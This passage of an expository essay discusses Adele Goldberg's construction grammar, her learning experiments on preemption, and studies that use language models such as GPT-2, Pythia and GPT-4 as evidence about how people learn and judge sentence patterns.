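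Yang had another explanation for the result. The participants already knew how "asleep" behaves, and may have treated "ablim" as another word of the same type. Hearing relative clauses would then have encouraged them to produce more. Goldberg and Boyd answered that all three groups heard equally many relative clauses, so hearing them cannot explain the result. They largely accept that participants treated "ablim" like "asleep", and they too think adults learned so quickly because they already had the category.

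### *Explain Me This*

*Explain Me This* (2019) takes its title from a sentence that native speakers reject and second-language learners often produce. As in the 1995 book, a word's meaning has to fit the construction. Goldberg told Pinheiro while she was writing the new book that two other factors then have opposite effects. The first, coverage, depends on how many different words a speaker has already heard in the construction, how varied they are and how closely the new word resembles them. Good coverage makes "She popped him a punch" acceptable even to someone who has never heard it. The second, preemption, blocks "Explain me this".

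Goldberg's (2016) lecture *Explain me this*, which preceded the book, started from two things that learners need to do. They have to understand other people's messages and choose words for their own. Anyone can work out what "Explain me this" means, but it competes with "Explain this to me" when learners choose their words.

The book defines constructions as "emergent clusters of lossy memory traces". "Lossy" is a term from data compression for methods that shrink files by discarding some of their detail. When people hear a sentence, they keep an incomplete record of its form, its meaning and the situation. Records of similar sentences overlap and form a cluster, which is the construction. The same description would suit much of what a neural network retains from its training. A cluster can be as specific as "I love you" or as general as the double-object construction, and a new sentence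 sounds natural if it is similar enough to those already in the cluster.

This is a better description of what speakers might have in their heads than the 1995 definition, but it is harder to use. With the earlier definition, a linguist could look at a sentence pattern and decide whether it qualified. Clusters overlap and have no clear edges, so it isn't obvious how to tell whether two similar patterns are one construction or two.

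### A few minutes and a childhood

The experiments show that people can learn a meaning for a sentence pattern from a handful of examples, and that adults can learn to avoid a wording without being told to. In ordinary life, a word that is common in one pattern usually has common competitors as well. The experiments separated these two causes by using sentences about a hamster that was "proud of himself".

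Children learn constructions more slowly and less completely. In 2012 Boyd and Goldberg reported that young children generalised an invented construction less fully than older learners who had heard the same examples. Wonnacott, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Input effects on the acquisition of a novel phrasal construction*, found that five-year-olds could extend such a construction to new verbs, but knew it better after three days of exposure than after one. Three days is very little next to the years that learning to avoid "the afraid boy" seems to take, and every participant in these studies already spoke a language. To find out whether ordinary speech contains enough evidence for preemption, a researcher would have to control everything a learner heard from the beginning, remove the sentences that supposedly provide that evidence, and see whether the learner still came to avoid "the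 afraid boy", which nobody can do with a child.

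## The evidence from language models: why Goldberg changed her mind and what she tested

Researchers can control everything a language model learns from, so they can remove certain sentences and see what it fails to learn without them. In 2024 Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald deleted every example of the pattern in "a beautiful five days", where "a" oddly goes with a plural noun, from a model's training text. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg explain in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) that the model still learned something about the pattern because related ones remained.

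Goldberg came to such work gradually. Her computational studies of 2016 to 2019 dealt with narrower questions, such as how learners generalise a construction and whether children hear words in more than one sense. One of these studies exposed a weakness in the tools of the time. The program word2vec gives each word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. Barak, Kong-Johnson and Goldberg (2019), in *Context Effects on Human Judgments of Similarity*, found that people judge the similarity of two words differently depending on the comparison they have just made. Word2vec matched people's judgements better when they were made without such a context. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, instead compute a new list of numbers for each word in each sentence.

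### Which wording people prefer

In *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models* (Hawkins, Yamakoshi et al., 2020), Goldberg and three colleagues tested whether transformers had learned which sentence patterns each verb favours, something her theory says speakers must learn verb by verb. People say both "Ava gave him a book" and "Ava gave a book to him", but they hardly ever say "Ava said him something". The team wrote 5,000 pairs of sentences contrasting these two patterns, using 200 verbs and varying the recipient from "him" to "a man from work". They showed 50 pairs to each of 1,011 people, who moved a slider towards the version they preferred.

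Linguists had traditionally divided these verbs into those that allow both wordings and those that allow only the one with "to". In the ratings, the verbs instead formed a continuum, and the recipient also affected how good a sentence sounded. In the double-object construction, a verb that supposedly requires "to" sounded better with "him" as the recipient than a verb that allows both wordings sounded with "a man from work".

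The researchers measured a model's preference by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. Across the 200 verbs, the ranking from the larger version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, correlated with people's at 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. Two halves of the human ratings correlated at 0.95. An older type of network did worse although it had more parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it learns, so size alone didn't explain the result. But GPT-2 had also learned from roughly ten times as much text, so Hawkins and colleagues couldn't tell whether its design or its training data made the difference.

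They also tried the models on recorded telephone conversations. GPT-2 picked the wording the speaker had used 93.5% of the time, slightly better than an earlier statistical method that needed linguists to label 14 features by hand. However, a simple program that counted sequences of up to five words was right 80% of the time, so much of the task can be done without much knowledge of grammar.

In her October 2020 essay for LINGUIST List, Goldberg took progress in machine learning as evidence that "language can be learned", but she thought learning it required communicative goals. She evidently accepted that a network could learn which wording people prefer, but she didn't expect one to hold a conversation.

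### ChatGPT and the 2024 article

In her 2024 article on language models, Goldberg admits that she had been "privately skeptical" that a model trained only on text would ever use language in a way people might mistake for a human's. Her doubt came from her own theory, in which a construction pairs a form with a function, because text seems to supply only the forms. She changed her mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

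She kept the theory and argued that the new models resemble people as the theory describes them. This is slightly awkward, since she had expected the models to fail and then counted their success in the theory's favour. Her argument makes sense if text contains more information about function than she had thought. The sentences around "She baked him a cake", for instance, often make it clear that he was meant to have the cake.

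Goldberg lists six parallels between people and language models. Both keep an imperfect, compressed record of what they have encountered and use it to handle similar new cases. They pick up the conventions of whoever they learn from, and they end up with a network of patterns that range from specific to general. They interpret words in context. Both can connect words that are far apart; people use working memory, and transformers use attention, a mechanism that weighs how relevant each piece of the text is to the others. Finally, people tend to be helpful, and companies now train models to be helpful too.

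The verb "hazard" illustrates how predicting words could produce a construction. In a billion-word corpus of American English, "a guess" follows the verb 49% of the time. When Goldberg asked 20 adults to continue "I can't try to hazard", about half added "a guess". A model that learns to predict the next word will pick up the same association. Where many words could come next, its predictions become less certain, so it in effect treats that position as an open slot.

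She concedes large differences between language models and people. ChatGPT learned from 300 billion words, about 23,000 times as many as a child who hears little speech has heard by age four. People also learn from their physical and social setting. She writes that no one could learn a new language just by listening to the radio, even for a billion years, because they would have no way to connect the words with anything.

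Goldberg thought compression and next-word prediction couldn't explain the models' sudden improvement, because both were decades old. She gave much of the credit to training in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rank highly. She compared this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers try to be relevant, truthful and clear, and listeners assume that they're trying. She noted that chimpanzees understand a person who reaches for food but not one who points to where it is hidden, apparently because they don't expect a signal to be helpful.

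The comparison is interesting, but her main evidence for it is weaker than she suggests. She writes that ChatGPT performed better with 1.3 billion parameters and this training than with 175 billion parameters and no such training. That result is about InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Human raters preferred its small version to the much larger GPT-3, but they judged how well the answers served the person who asked, and a model can improve at that without learning any more English.

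The article also reproduces answers that GPT-4 gave in March 2023, when Goldberg entered each prompt once. They illustrate her argument well but do not test it. GPT-4 correctly explained "she sneezed the foam off the cappuccino" and "3 computers ago", but it failed on an altered version of a well-known riddle. In the original, a surgeon can't operate on a boy because "he's my son", and the solution is that the surgeon is his mother. Goldberg's version stated that the surgeon was the boy's adoptive father, but GPT-4 answered that the surgeon was his "adopted mother". Two of her colleagues also missed the change.

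In one paragraph of the article, Goldberg warns that AI models can exaggerate the biases in their training text, repeat falsehoods and make propaganda easy to produce. She guessed that ChatGPT was accurate perhaps 80% of the time, which might be often enough to lull people into trusting it. She calls for careful thought about the consequences but proposes no specific measures. She then argues that these concerns are no reason to deny what the models can do.

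### Two constructions inside a model

A model could match people's preferences without organising sentences as people do, so Rakshit and Goldberg (2025), in *Meaning-infused grammar*, examined a model's internal representations. They used Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download and inspect, and reused the sentence pairs from 2020. Pythia processes a sentence in 24 successive layers, each of which represents every word as a long list of numbers. For each layer, they averaged these lists over the sentence and compressed the result to 150 numbers, which kept about 88% of the variation. Each sentence became a point in a 150-dimensional space, with the sentences of each construction forming a cloud of points.

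They then sorted the sentences into five tiers by how strongly people preferred the wording. "Maria asked him some questions" is in the top tier because people strongly prefer it to the version with "to". "Michael took the woman the blanket" is in the bottom tier, where either wording is acceptable. Every sentence clearly belongs to one construction or the other, so if Pythia encoded only word order, the two clouds should be equally far apart in every tier.

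Rakshit and Goldberg measured the separation in two ways. The first, energy distance, compares distances between the clouds with distances inside them:

(energy distance)² = 2 × (average distance between the clouds) − (average distance within one cloud) − (average distance within the other)

It is zero only if the clouds have the same distribution. For the second measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, they scattered 1,000 reference points at random, assigned each sentence to the nearest point and compared how the two constructions' sentences were spread over the points. This score runs from 0 to about 0.69, where 0.69 means no overlap.

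On both measures, the clouds were furthest apart in the top tier and closest in the bottom tier at nearly every layer, with the other tiers in order between them. The top tier scored about 0.6 on the second measure, close to the maximum. The pattern also held for other Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One would expect this if the model's constructions were clusters with clear central cases and less clear edges, as Goldberg thinks people's are.

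Vocabulary alone could also explain why the two clouds are separate. The top tier combines double-object sentences whose verbs favour that construction with "to" sentences whose verbs favour "to", so the clouds would be separate even if the model represented only the words. Goldberg could reply that a construction's typical words are part of what speakers know about it. But a linguist who rejects her theory could accept the same measurements.

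The distances also don't show that Pythia uses the difference when it predicts words. To find that out, researchers have to change something inside a model and see how its output changes. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), including Goldberg, did this for ambiguous pronouns in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it mean the suitcase. They traced this effect to a fairly small group of attention components that carry information from the decisive word. Rakshit and Goldberg planned similar work on verbs.

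A revised version of *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) identifies another gap. The 2020 and 2025 studies confirm what linguists already knew about people, and don't test what a model does with a new verb it has seen in only one of the two constructions. Goldberg's experiments with invented words addressed that question.

The Pythia study bears on her view of communicative goals because neither Pythia nor GPT-2 was trained to be helpful, yet both learned a good deal about when people prefer each construction. Such training may matter for conversation, but a model can evidently learn this much grammar without it.

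In her April talk *Lessons from LLMs for Human Language*, Goldberg (2026) described a model that Rakshit had trained from scratch on text without 20 family word pairs, such as "mom and dad". The model tended to put the male word first, but less so after further training on text that included "mother and dad". This fits Goldberg's explanation of how "aunts and uncles" became the usual order.

The same talk covered a study of GPT-4 on "island" constraints, which generative linguists have usually explained with formal syntax. "What did Gabriel say that she ate?" is fine, but "What did Gabriel grumble that she ate?" sounds odd. Goldberg argues that a question makes what it asks about prominent, whereas "grumble" draws attention to the manner of speaking and leaves what she ate in the background. In an earlier experiment with Nicole Cuneo, people found questions less acceptable the more the original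 sentence put that information in the background. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern, and it rated the odd questions higher after a sentence that emphasised the relevant word. The researchers included new sentences, so GPT-4 can't simply have memorised the ratings, but it may have learned from the many linguists who have written about islands.

### The dispute over simple statements

In 2024 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and colleagues reported that people answered about 90% of a set of simple comprehension questions correctly, and that language models did worse. They concluded that the models were insensitive to underlying meaning. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (2026), Goldberg and three co-authors, including Rakshit and Hu, disagree, arguing that the questions are not simple.

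In one item, Cleo kisses Alice and Mary kisses them both, in sentences that switch between active and passive. The question is "In this context, was Mary kissed?", and the required answer is no. Anyone who assumes that Cleo or Alice kissed her back gets it wrong. Four in ten items asked about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually return.

The researchers gave the items to 120 people. Half saw the statements and the question together, and the other half saw the question only after the statements had disappeared. The scores for Falcon and GPT-4 below come from an earlier version of the paper, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*.

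| Who or what answered | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| People who could reread the statements | 85 |
| People who could not | 73 |
| Falcon-180B-chat | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 81 |
| o1-mini | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 |

Whether Falcon and GPT-4 did better than people depends on which people they are compared with. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the comparison with people who couldn't reread, since listeners can't replay speech. But a model has the whole text available when it answers, as they acknowledge, and that is more like being able to reread. If the comparison is with people who could reread, Dentella and colleagues were right about the models they tested, but their conclusion doesn't hold for o1-mini and GPT-5, which made no mistakes.

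Rakshit and colleagues had two other objections. Llama-2-70B had given some wrong answers, but when they compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no", the correct answer was more probable on every item. They also asked 350 people to check how Dentella's team had marked 840 longer answers from the models. They counted a mark as an error only when at least four in five of the people who checked that answer agreed. Dentella's team had wrongly failed 191 answers and wrongly passed 54. For well over a third of the answers, the checkers didn't reach that level of agreement either way, so it is hard to give the models an exact score.

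The paper also examines seven sentences that Dentella's team had used to show that models misjudge grammar. One was the same type of sentence as "Rats rats rat rat rats", which is grammatical in generative theory because it can mean that rats which other rats inform on also inform on rats. Ordinary speakers disagreed with the supposedly correct judgement on six of the seven. GPT-4o's ratings of similar sentences were closer to those of ordinary speakers, but closer to the theorists' when the prompt told it to answer as a generative linguist. Seven sentences are too few to show how closely a model matches people in general, but they show that Dentella's team needed to collect people's judgements before using the sentences to test models.

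Weissweiler and colleagues argue more generally that researchers shouldn't fault models for breaking strict rules that people don't follow either. For example, a strict rule would make "red hair" mean hair that is red, but people use the phrase for hair that is closer to orange.

Members of Dentella's team had already objected to this sort of defence. In a dispute over grammaticality judgements, Leivada, Günther and Dentella complained in *Reply to Hu et al* (2024) that their critics held people and models to different standards. The same complaint would apply to a comparison in which only people have to answer from memory.

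*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group, compared how 25 models, including GPT-5, and 313 people interpreted "if" sentences in four languages. Suppose Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and he doesn't mow it. Strictly, he might still get the money for another reason, but people usually infer that he won't. If she says "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", people infer that the pizza is there whether or not he is hungry. The models were less consistent. Some followed strict logic and ignored what the speaker would normally mean, while others applied one interpretation to both kinds of sentence.

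This makes the perfect scores in the table look less human. People did worst on the questions about kissing and hugging because they drew a reasonable inference, and so did Bard and Gemini, the weakest models. GPT-5 got even those questions right. Rakshit and colleagues accept that a model can do better than people on such puzzles because it isn't like them.

### Models as evidence about people

Some critics think no result of this kind could tell us anything about human language. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models "useless for linguistics". They argue that models need vast amounts of data and analyse strings of words, whereas human language depends on a mental system that builds structured thoughts. They were responding to an article in which Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, Goldberg's co-author, argued that linguists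 should use the models. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defended that position against 25 commentaries.

A language model that learns a grammatical pattern from text is a counterexample to the claim that nobody could learn that pattern from examples without innate knowledge of grammar. But it shows only that such learning is possible, and from far more words than children hear. Even GPT-2 learned from about eight billion words.

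A model may also learn things that people wouldn't. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments that train models on artificial languages that break the usual patterns of human grammar. These are generally harder for GPT-2 to learn than real languages, but in one study it predicted an "impossible" version of Italian slightly better than real Italian. If a network can learn a language that people couldn't, its success with English is weaker evidence that people learn English in the same way.

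Leivada and colleagues also tested what a model's probabilities measure. In eight models, nonsense such as "a glass of cold laptops" lowered a sentence's probability more than bad grammar such as "a glass of water cold". A low probability therefore doesn't show that a model has detected a grammatical error. This barely weakens the 2020 study, which used probabilities to predict people's preferences, because those preferences also depend on more than grammar. It wouldn't trouble Goldberg much either, since she denies that grammar is separate from meaning.

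She has more reason to worry when models get meaning wrong. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models struggled with the caused-motion construction, the pattern in the sentence about the foam. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reported better results for the family of expressions that includes "let alone".

Most of the models in these studies are now old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, Pythia, Llama 2 and GPT-4 from 2023, and even GPT-5 from August 2025. Their age matters more for the failures, which a newer model may not repeat, than for the successes. If a small model from 2023 learned when people prefer "gave her the book", then text contains enough information to learn it.

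Researchers could test preemption in a similar way, by training one model on about as much language as a child hears and another on the same language without sentences like "the boy who's afraid". If only the first model learned to avoid "the afraid boy", that would answer Yang's objection that such sentences are too rare to learn from. Researchers would still have to study children to find out whether they learn from these sentences too.
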